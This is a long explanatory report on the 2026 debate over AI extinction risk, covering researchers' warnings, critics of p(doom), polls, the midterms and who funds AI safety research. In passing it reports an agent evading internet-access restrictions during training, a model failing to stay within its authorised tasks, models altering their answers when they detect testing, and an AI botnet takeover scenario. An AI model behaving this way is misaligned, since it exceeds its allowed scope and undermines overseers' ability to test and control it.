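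Minutes after Coxon's announcement, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the probability of this happening within the next decade above 10 per cent. Hubinger also said that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

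Coxon's post got over 110 million views within days. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) attributed the panic to millions of people discovering that leading AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of extinction. Those researchers had done so for years, but few outsiders had heard a current employee of a leading company state a figure so bluntly. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026), the blogger Wennerberg thought Hubinger sounded like someone sharing a fun fact.

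Better-known researchers supported the warning. Hinton told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of doom was "not unreasonable", but also said that nobody really knew how to estimate it sensibly. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Amodei, had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and that he said he was joining the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit. His change of mind deserves some weight because he had been one of the field's more optimistic people, but it is still a judgement about the future, and he was taking a job that depended on the danger being serious.

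### Amodei's essay and the September pause

On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards, according to Veiga (2026), *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, for the Associated Press. Amodei meant a botnet, a network of machines that malware puts under common control. Such a botnet could do billions of dollars of damage and disrupt power or water supplies without coming close to killing everyone. Some experts consider even that scenario far-fetched because the internet has so many separate parts, according to Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*.

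Amodei wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems without stopping it. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate. The Romanian news agency Mediafax reported that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture planned to spend at least $1 billion over five years on such evaluation. Altman and Musk both endorsed the idea of slowing down. Such an endorsement commits a company to little until rivals agree how much to slow down, and Anthropic itself continued to compete.

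Trump opposed any slowdown, partly because he feared China would gain an advantage, and called the warnings a "hoax". At the end of September he met technology executives at the White House, where they signed a voluntary agreement to police themselves. That month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until federal safety rules were in place.

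OpenAI reported another failure in late September. During a training run, an agent had got round restrictions on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run and said it would also pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools. Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests. The pause supports the view that companies can stop when they see a danger, although OpenAI acted after the agent had got round its restrictions, and the company could still decide when to resume.

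### How much could Coxon know?

Many people judged the September warnings by their opinion of Coxon, and journalists got some facts about him wrong. Veiga wrote that "two former Anthropic safety researchers" had aired their concerns a few days before Amodei's essay. The description fits neither Coxon, who had worked on pretraining, nor Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay for the British magazine Prospect, Philip Ball called Coxon a junior researcher and suggested that both he and Hubinger might be "mere foot soldiers". This understates the role of Hubinger, who led the company's alignment research.

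A headline also called Coxon a whistleblower, but he had no secret document or hidden accident to reveal. He told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals. He worried about where the competitive pressure to move fast would lead, and he thought the industry sometimes used an exaggerated fear of OpenAI or China to justify pushing on.

Coxon's finances count against the suspicion that he was advertising AI. Anthropic's employees must stay six months before they own any of their shares, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, and he left after four. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but accusing the company of gambling with people's lives was unlikely to raise their value. He might have hoped for fame or a new career as a critic, but the evidence still favours the view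 that he believed what he said, although his sincerity doesn't show that he was right.

Coxon was well placed to describe how his colleagues talked and how quickly the models were improving. He said that models could now detect when researchers were testing them and adjusted their answers accordingly, and that he saw this routinely in his work. Hubinger's public agreement supports Coxon's claim that people building AI really fear it, though two employees are too few to show how common the fear is.

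Coxon's job gave him no comparable knowledge of whether AI could kill everyone, which depends on biology, weapons, the resilience of governments and many other things that pretraining researchers don't study. He admitted on X that he needed to get better at explaining how AI would end humanity, and that specific scenarios were very difficult to convey. According to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, Marcus, a scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, made the broader objection that most insiders who predict doom know very little about the fields from which they expect it to come.

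People also changed Coxon's claim as they repeated it. He had written that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, but this soon circulated as a deadline. Davila Montenegro (2026), a physicist who writes about science communication, points out in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* how much a date adds to the claim. Someone who predicts extinction by 2030 must argue that AI will have dangerous abilities by then, that people will deploy it, that it will defeat the safeguards, and that it will then kill everyone.

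Multiplying guessed probabilities for each step can also mislead, because the steps may depend on one another. When two steps each have a 50 per cent chance, the chance of both is 25 per cent if they are independent, but 50 per cent if the same flaw would cause both. A forecaster therefore has to explain how the steps are connected as well as how likely each one is.

### Critics of the numbers

Marcus rejected the 2030 date but took the danger more seriously than many other critics did. He thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI was likely to do soon, and titled one post "No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030". But he also called Coxon's account a disconcerting and plausible view of dangerous thinking at two leading companies. He was evidently concerned about present harm as well, since he discussed the account alongside a warning from the mathematician Terence Tao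 that AI was discouraging mathematicians from collaborating and sharing information.

Narayanan and Kapoor objected to the probabilities themselves. They republished a 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology, with a new introduction, under the title *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept that forecasters are sincere and that numbers are usually useful, and Narayanan advises a project that collects experts' forecasts about AI. But they say the estimates of extinction risk do not come from any tested model or method, so a figure such as 10 per cent makes a vague fear look like a measurement. They also argue that a government should give its citizens reasons when it restricts their freedom, and that an unexplained number does not meet that obligation.

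The argument is strong against a law that rests only on someone's p(doom), but much weaker against a rule that responds to a documented break-in by, for example, requiring a company to let independent experts inspect its tests. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the culture of p(doom) hinders safety in the broader sense, and they want a "big tent" movement that is not centred on superintelligence.

People also gave probabilities for quite different events, which made the figures easy to confuse. Some of the estimates in circulation that autumn were these:

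| Who made the estimate | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | The next decade | Above 10% |
| Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher | Misaligned AI leaves a person dead, enslaved or unable to live normally | One year | Perhaps 20% |
| Dario Amodei, in 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated | 25% |
| AI forecasting systems | AI kills about a billion people | By 2030 | Below 0.5% |
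| AI forecasting systems | AI kills about a billion people | By 2050 | Below 5% |

Shlegeris's estimate includes wars and other collateral damage that most people would survive, so it isn't an estimate of extinction. But Hubinger's estimate contradicts the last row. Anything that killed all humans by 2036 would also have killed a billion people by 2050, so the first can't be more likely than the second.

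The forecasts in the last two rows come from a project involving Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for testing experts' predictions. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, likes that the project also covers much smaller disasters, such as the loss of a thousand lives. People can check those forecasts and may learn something about the forecasts of larger disasters. Nobody yet knows whether an AI system is any better than Hubinger at estimating the chance of an event that has never happened.

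Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what event the probability refers to. He uses a standard formula, R = H × E × V, in which risk (R) is the chance of a hazard (H) multiplied by the value of what is exposed to it (E) and by how vulnerable that is (V). For a flood, these would be the chance of high water, the value of the houses near the river, and the share of that value the water would destroy. For extinction, everyone is clearly exposed, but Benthall complains that "AI" is far too vague to be a hazard. He thinks more ordinary losses are much more likely, and notes that the alarm came just as AI companies were about to sell shares to the public.

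Some researchers have tried to be more specific about the hazard. RBC-Ukraine's *95 сценаріїв катастрофи через ШІ* describes a review, published in November, of 3,184 documents. Only 58 of them, fewer than 2 per cent, set out at least one complete path to extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation or a permanent dystopia. The reviewers found 95 scenarios in these 58 and divided many of them into stages, so that other experts could judge how realistic each stage is. This partly answers Benthall, although the reviewers warn that the number of scenarios is not a measure of their likelihood. The small share of documents with a complete path also supports his complaint that most writing on the subject leaves the path unclear.

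### Critics of the path and of the messengers

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, examined some paths to human extinction in detail. They found that nuclear weapons could not kill everyone in the scenarios they studied, but they could not rule out extinction through engineered diseases or a deliberate change to the atmosphere. According to Gulf News, they also concluded that strict safeguards currently prevented AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons, though this might change if governments gave AI a part in launch decisions. They expected people to oversee any biological attack.

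An AI system acting alone would need a considerable ability to act in the physical world, and its preparations might take long enough for people to notice and stop them. These findings leave extinction possible but make it look slower and more difficult than Coxon's posts suggest. Michael Vermeer, a RAND researcher, told *Nature* that some predictions rest on so many unverifiable assumptions that the debate risks becoming a matter of faith, according to Mediafax. Researchers might avoid this by doing as RAND did, examining particular weapons and what using each would require rather than discussing a general fear.

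Ball was more interested in why people believed the warnings. He pointed out that Bostrom, Hawking and others had made them for years, and that reporters rarely asked where the claims came from because they assumed that the people who build AI must understand its dangers best. Ball blamed companies for promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and thought critics should challenge that story before arguing about percentages. He quoted Emily Bender, who complained about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Coxon's case supports both Ball and Bender, because journalists treated a pretraining researcher as an authority on extinction. But explaining why people trust insiders doesn't establish whether the insiders are right, and Hinton and Christiano had much more relevant experience than Coxon.

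Alex Kantrowitz, the journalist behind Big Technology, thought the public was hearing only two opinions: that AI would quite likely kill everyone, and that such warnings were just marketing. He rejected both, though he considered the fear sincere and thought the attack on Hugging Face gave a glimpse of how a system might treat people as obstacles to its goal. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, dismissed the extinction scenarios as childish science fiction. He said they help leading companies recruit a certain kind of employee, and he suspected that this, rather than attracting customers, was the motive for the warnings. He also sits on a council that advises OpenAI on frontier risks.

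### Pinker and Alexander

Steven Pinker questioned the idea of superintelligence itself. That autumn Scott Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker replied in an open letter that live debates are confrontational and bad for finding the truth, and offered four arguments in writing. Alexander answered with his own open letter.

Pinker's first argument is that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a single quantity that increases from animals to people and then to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and is limited by what it can learn from observation and experiment.

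Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, whatever the word means, and that nobody has shown why progress should stop just short of human ability. He compared intelligence to size. People may disagree about whether a tall thin man is bigger than a short fat one, but a cruise ship is bigger than both. He also cited a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in which a single factor explained about 80 per cent of the variation in AI models' test scores. Models that are better at one kind of task are therefore usually better at others. Finally, he pointed out that Pinker had doubted in 2023 that models would improve exponentially, when they still failed at simple puzzles that later models solved.

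Alexander is more convincing than Pinker on whether intelligence can be a useful general measure. But the study's result covers only abilities that researchers have tests for, and a model that writes and programs better than its predecessor may be no better at running a laboratory. Alexander's examples also don't answer the second half of Pinker's argument. A superhuman scientist would still have to do experiments, which take time and equipment, so nobody could predict from its intelligence alone how fast it could become dangerous. Researchers at RAND reached a similar conclusion by studying weapons.

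Alexander also accused Pinker of personal attacks, which Pinker denied, and called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable". He joked that he had proposed a debate only because California law forbids duels. Neither man does AI research for a living, but both have large audiences and had reason to care whether readers still thought them honest.

### What the public thought

Americans were uneasy about the speed of AI well before the summer. In a January 2026 poll of 1,005 registered voters, 6 in 10 said the use of AI in the United States was moving too fast, according to Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026). In a poll of adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC before the November midterm elections, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent at about the right speed and 8 per cent too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say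 AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

From 16 to 18 September, just after Amodei's essay, CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most people worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked directly about extinction in an October poll. A third of respondents saw a high risk of extinction from the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

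| Poll in 2026 | Subject of the question | Overall result | Party differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | Speed at which people are adopting AI | 6 in 10: too fast | Democrats more likely than Republicans to say so |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | AI harming people and the pace of development | Slow it down, don't stop it | Views don't closely follow party |
| AP-NORC, before the midterms | Speed of AI development | 64%: too fast | About three-quarters of Democrats, half of Republicans |
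| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | Human extinction due to AI | 33%: high risk | 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents, 24% of Republicans |

The share of people who thought AI was moving too fast was nearly the same in January as in the autumn. The two polls aren't fully comparable, because one question was about AI's use and the other about its development, and only one poll was limited to voters. Still, the incidents and resignations may have changed what people worried about more than how many were worried. In January, people over 65 were more likely than those under 30 to say "too fast", while the later AP-NORC poll found more concern among the under-30s. Young people may have become more worried during the year, or the different questions may explain the difference.

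In the October poll, the public's main fear was hacking rather than extinction, with 73 per cent seeing a high risk of AI breaking into secure computers. The figure was 65 per cent for AI eliminating many jobs and 54 per cent for it increasing economic inequality. Respondents could interpret "high risk" as they liked, so one might apply it to a 5 per cent chance of extinction and another only to something likely.

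About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and roughly as many wanted it to protect workers. Most people in both parties agreed on these two aims, but Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats cared more about protecting the environment. About 4 in 10 people trusted neither party on AI.

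### The midterms and the weeks after

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits part of their success to anger over data centres, the huge buildings full of computers that run AI. Gina Hinojosa, elected governor of Texas, and Sherrod Brown, elected senator for Ohio, appealed to that anger, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*. NDTV Profit counted 43 cities that voted to restrict data centres.

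It is unclear how many votes AI changed. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), from the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, cites a poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Larger shares named government corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. Voters who fear higher electricity bills and voters who fear extinction may also choose the same candidate, so the election results can't show which concern mattered more.

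Greg Casar combined the two in his election statement, promising to protect Americans' "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires". Activists had found it harder to combine them. Wennerberg described a talk by the technology critic Paris Marx, who considers the apocalypse a science-fiction story that advertises AI and makes its everyday harms look small. When Wennerberg asked why campaigners against extinction and opponents of data centres had so little to do with each other, the audience laughed. Wennerberg thought the safety researchers were sincere but either announced the danger too casually or obscured it with qualifications.

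After the election, safety advocates still disagreed about what to ask for. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a dispute between those who want developers to stop making AI more capable and those who want the most responsible developers to stay ahead. The second strategy resembles the reasoning Coxon attributed to Anthropic when he resigned. On 10 November the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, predicted that during 2027 AI would match the employees of a leading laboratory at research. If that is right, advocates have little time to win support for either plan.

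Anthropic sold shares to the public later that autumn. *Experts Warn AI Apocalypse Risk Is Exceptionally High Within Three Years*, a summary by the aggregator Head Topics, describes it as a trillion-dollar company at the time. Kantrowitz had expected the researchers' warnings to make such a sale harder. The warnings did not prevent it, though nobody can tell what investors would have paid if Coxon and Hubinger had kept quiet.

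## Who pays for research on AI risk

Outside the AI companies, most of the money for research on extinction risk has come from a few people who made fortunes in technology. Older foundations with broader interests, such as Ford and MacArthur, have paid for much of the work on present harms. Both kinds of donor have opinions about which dangers matter most, and critics suspect that those opinions affect what researchers study and find.

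### From Musk's gift to the collapse of FTX

In January 2015 Musk promised the Future of Life Institute $10 million, saying that an open letter from leading AI researchers had convinced him. In July, Kumar (2015) announced in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that the institute had chosen 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants to share about $7 million. According to Business Insider's *We now know how Elon Musk's $10 million donation will help ensure*, $1.2 million of this came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

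Only some of the projects were about superintelligence. A team at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, studied how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human interests, while other teams worked on machines that explain their decisions, the economic effects of AI, and human control of weapons. Tegmark himself said the danger of the *Terminator* scenario was that "it distracts from the real issues posed by future AI".

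Open Philanthropy soon became the largest funder. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. It gave the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. In late 2022 it gave $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, which published the one-sentence extinction statement in May 2023.

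Longterm Wiki, an online database, cites an outside estimate that Open Philanthropy had spent about $336 million on AI safety by the end of 2024, or 12 per cent of all its giving. That estimate must use a narrow definition of AI safety, because Open Philanthropy's own figure for 2024 alone is half that amount.

For most of 2022 the field seemed to have a second very rich funder. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund that February and planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in the first year. By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute (2023). About $20 million of this went to AI, less than went to either biological risks such as pandemics or effective altruism. Kahn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, reported that the total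 had reached $160 million by September. This included $15 million for Longview, a philanthropic group that listed the fund's chief executive as an adviser.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The fund's team resigned the same day and warned that it probably could not honour many of its commitments. Grantees then faced demands to return money they had already received, because FTX's creditors had a claim on it. Effective Ventures, a charity at the centre of the effective altruism movement, agreed to repay about $26.8 million, according to Protos' *FTX-funded charity Effective Ventures agrees to return donations*. *FTX Examiner Report*, a forum post from Open Philanthropy's lawyers, notes that the estate collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without going to court, though many of these were unrelated to AI. The deadline for new claims passed in November 2024, according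 to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*.

AI safety lost less in grants than the size of Bankman-Fried's fund suggests, but it also lost whatever he would have given later. The damage to its reputation is harder to measure. Moskovitz himself wrote that effective altruism had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's unethical behaviour or given him convenient excuses for it.

### What safety funders give now

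Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute, provides most of the money the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the fund said it expected to distribute $34.92 million from that year's round. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), which uses a slightly different count, put AI's share at about $29 million.

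The American government has funded some of this research through the National Science Foundation (NSF). *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research* reported that, after a year of negotiation, the NSF had invited proposals for $20 million of safety research. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million. The NSF later announced awards worth $10.9 million and has since archived the programme.

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, has rapidly increased its spending on AI. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and $352 million in August 2026 alone. It gives two main reasons for the increase: AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years, and other donors may soon enter the field, so organisations need time to grow first.

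Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It also approved $10 million for an institute to interest mathematicians in AI safety, 12 days after first discussing the idea. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. This speeds up funding but leaves a great deal to the judgement of two people.

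| Funder of AI safety | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $20–40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

The figures for Coefficient Giving come from the organization itself. The others come from *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide for people seeking grants, and many of them are guesses. For example, the bulletin gets Longview's figure for 2026 by doubling what the group reported for the first half of the year. The bulletin's entries, including those for smaller funders, total roughly $550 million for 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion for 2026, but some of this money is counted twice because funders give to one another.

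These sums cover more than research and leave out part of the field. Coefficient Giving's totals include technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which includes training and recruiting people. The bulletin leaves out the British government's AI Security Institute and the safety teams inside AI companies, two of the field's main employers. Companies also pay for some outside work. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists 11 projects that shared a little over $5 million. Anthropic and Accenture's planned spending on outside evaluation would be far larger.

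### Money for work on present harms

Gebru's institute, DAIR, began in 2021 with $1 million from the Ford Foundation over three years and $1 million from the MacArthur Foundation over two. Ford gave it another $1.1 million in August 2023. On 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley Park summit opened, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI and the public interest, without saying over how many years.

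Ford, MacArthur and the Omidyar Network then joined seven other funders in a larger coalition, Humanity AI, in October 2025. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes a five-year commitment to democracy, education, culture, work and security. It does not list each member's contribution. Members make some grants separately, from their existing programmes, and others through a shared fund. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025), the members want to reduce AI developers' influence over how the technology evolves.

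The shared fund announced its first grants on 12 May 2026. Granted AI's *Ten Foundations, $500 Million, One Pooled Fund* (2026) puts the total at more than $18 million, including $10 million that the coalition reserved for an open call. DAIR and the AI Now Institute received $500,000 each, according to Causeartist's *Humanity AI Awards $18M to Shape AI for the Public Good* (2026). The two reports give different numbers of grantees.

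Humanity AI's commitment averages $100 million a year, less than a third of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025. The coalition's money will also support artists, schools and journalism, and some of it may pay for grants that the foundations would have made anyway. Coefficient Giving's total covers only AI safety and leaves out other donors to that field. Funding for discrimination research may therefore be even further behind funding for safety research than the comparison suggests, although universities and companies also pay for some discrimination research.

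Two NSF programmes make a fairer comparison, because both combine public and philanthropic money. The safety programme announced $10.9 million. A programme on responsible technology, with the Ford Foundation among its partners, gave more than $18 million to 44 teams in its first awards in 2025, according to Granted AI's *AI Ethics Grants*. The safety programme's sum was smaller, but the second programme also covers biotechnology and other subjects.

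The funding gap is widest between independent research groups. The grants to DAIR mentioned above total $3.6 million since 2021, while Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for one safety laboratory, Redwood Research. DAIR has had other donors, and Redwood's experiments need expensive computing, but neither fact comes close to explaining the difference.

### Was the money taken from ethics?

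Safety research took money from ethics research only if donors would otherwise have funded ethics, and there is little sign that the large private donors would have. Moskovitz and Tuna's other causes include global health, farm animal welfare and protection against pandemics, so money that Open Philanthropy didn't spend on AI safety would more likely have gone to one of those than to a study of biased software. Coefficient Giving says it is also giving significantly more to global health and farm animal welfare in 2026, so even their funding has not shrunk.

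People involved in the 2015 programme thought it was funding something new. Open Philanthropy called it an important step for a "nascent" field. Francesca Rossi, who won one of the grants and was president of an international AI conference, said it filled a gap in research funding. Neither was neutral, but their description fits a field that then had almost no grant programmes of its own.

Ethics organisations also received larger commitments after the 2023 warnings than before them. This is evidence against a collapse in their funding, but it does not rule out a smaller loss.

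A trade-off is more likely where people with different priorities share a budget, as they do at the NSF. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million of the $20 million that the NSF planned to spend. If the NSF supplied the other $15 million, Open Philanthropy directed that public money towards safety, and some of it might otherwise have paid for research on fairness. But Ford and its partners could direct public money in the same way through the responsible-technology programme.

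New funding for research on AI risk can also draw researchers away from AI ethics, even if no ethics grant is cancelled. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to ask for larger budgets so that they can pay higher salaries. A young computer scientist who cares about both bias and loss of control has a reason to choose the field that pays better. It is not known how many have made that choice.

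Some AI safety funding has gone to ethics researchers. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund added a "Fairness Track" to its grant round, and its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names Atoosa Kasirzadeh, the philosopher who described accumulative risk, as an assessor. Longterm Wiki lists a $170,000 grant from the fund in 2025 to Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell University. The grant is small, but it is evidence against the idea that safety donors only draw resources away from ethics.

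### Priorities and relabelling

Funders influence research most openly by publishing what they want. Tallinn's published priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI. His fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, says these priorities play "a guiding role" in its decisions, although its assessors may support other work. Coefficient Giving usually finds grantees through its own research rather than through applications, which makes its staff's opinions even more important. A laboratory studying whether AI might resist being switched off would have trouble fitting into any of Humanity AI's priorities except perhaps security.

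This is normal in philanthropy, but it is more of a problem in AI safety because applicants have few funders to choose from. Coefficient Giving accounted for around 70 per cent of the money in the bulletin's table for 2025. A researcher who thinks its strategy is wrong can still say so, but takes a larger financial risk than someone in a field with 20 funders of similar size.

Researchers may also describe their existing work in whatever terms a funder prefers. The NSF's safety call would have made this easy, because it was open to work on transparency and on detecting unusual behaviour, topics that computer scientists had studied without mentioning AI safety. The 2015 grants were similarly broad. Thomas Dietterich, then president of the AAAI, received one to study how a learning system could recognise that it was failing in an unfamiliar situation. That problem matters for a superintelligence,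 but also for an ordinary medical program.

None of this proves that anyone relabelled their work. A broad call for proposals may attract people who have changed direction, and a researcher may use the word "safety" because it is accurate. Comparing the same people's proposals and papers before and after such a call would help to show whether their research changed or only its description. If their methods and problems stayed the same while their introductions changed, the new money funded less new research than the totals suggest, and counts of safety papers overstate how many scientists worry about extinction.

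### Fellows in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. American law allows non-profits to pay for such placements.

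Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow handling AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to get a licence before working on advanced AI, also had a Horizon fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI.

Deborah Raji feared that Open Philanthropy's network would lead senators to neglect bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licences would protect the largest companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought Congress would probably give AI serious attention only once, so choosing the wrong subject could be a serious mistake. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, said fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests.

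Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk or send fellows to chosen offices. His reply is not fully consistent with an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022, which said the programme would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also said that candidates did not need any particular worldview.

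The senators' offices mainly replied that senators make their own decisions. A spokesperson for Martin Heinrich said his fellow always worked under senior staff, and Todd Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy. But a fellow can influence a law without making the final decision, for example by drafting a section or suggesting which experts to invite.

Some of the critics suspected a financial motive. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy officer, Luke Muehlhauser, sat on the company's board. Another Open Philanthropy leader, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president. Moskovitz promised to put any return into philanthropy, and a spokesperson said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. These are fairly good answers to the charge of seeking personal profit, but they don't answer Stretton, because a donor can have a strong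 interest in a policy without earning anything from it.

David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. An advantage of disclosure is that nobody has to prove a bad motive first. Fortune (2023) went too far in calling the influence covert, since Horizon named its fellows on its website, but visitors might not have known who funded Horizon.

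Politico's reporting shows that the fellows had access to lawmakers but contains less evidence that they changed a law. The clearest sign of any influence concerns RAND, which received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 to study AI and biological risks. One of its researchers, Jeff Alstott, sent a licensing proposal to about 40 congressional staff and later testified in the Senate. Senator Mitt Romney said testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", which suggests he was already worried. RAND said its rules prevented any funder from influencing its conclusions.

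Horizon's fellows may matter more over a whole career. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommended Horizon to donors, reports that everyone who had completed the fellowship stayed in policy or public service. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* describes the government's lack of technical expertise, which Horizon was meant to address. The American Association for the Advancement of Science also placed AI fellows in Congress, with substantial support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. A senator who turned Horizon away might therefore have ended up with a fellow paid partly by those companies.

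### AI Impacts and its donors

The conflict-of-interest argument also applies to research results. AI Impacts runs the best-known surveys of AI researchers. In the largest, half the respondents put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5 per cent or more. Critics have asked whether such results can be trusted, given who funds AI Impacts.

By July 2022 AI Impacts had received over $450,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $250,000 from the FTX Future Fund, over $180,000 from Open Philanthropy and $75,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to *AI Impacts (Organisation)*. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of AI Impacts* records another $341,000 from Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute in 2023. AI Impacts publishes a list of its supporters and, while raising money for 2023, said its new work was being done at MIRI. Nearly all of its donors were worried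 about existential risk, so having several of them gave it little independence from that view.

The best objections to the survey do not depend on who paid for it. Dietterich told Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed the perspective of people who fear extinction. Some questions asked respondents to suppose that machines would eventually outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, answered the questions and later regretted it because they did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell complained that AI Impacts had not recruited from the main conferences on AI ethics. Anyone can check these objections against the questionnaire and the list of conferences.

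Katja Grace, who led the survey, admitted that she could hardly stop people from objecting to her links with effective altruism. She said that she had written a detailed article arguing against the view that AI will cause extinction, and that her colleagues disagreed with one another more than outsiders thought. She argued that at least one survey should ask researchers about existential risk. Her article is some evidence that she is fair, but it isn't evidence about whether a survey question is well worded.

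A donor could influence a survey through its subject, wording, choice of respondents or publication. It would be much harder to influence the answers of 2,778 researchers, most of whom had no connection with AI Impacts. The concern about extinction may also come before the funding. People who worry about extinction are more likely to start an organisation that asks about it, and they then look for donors who share the worry. In that case, the money keeps the survey going but doesn't explain the choice of questions.

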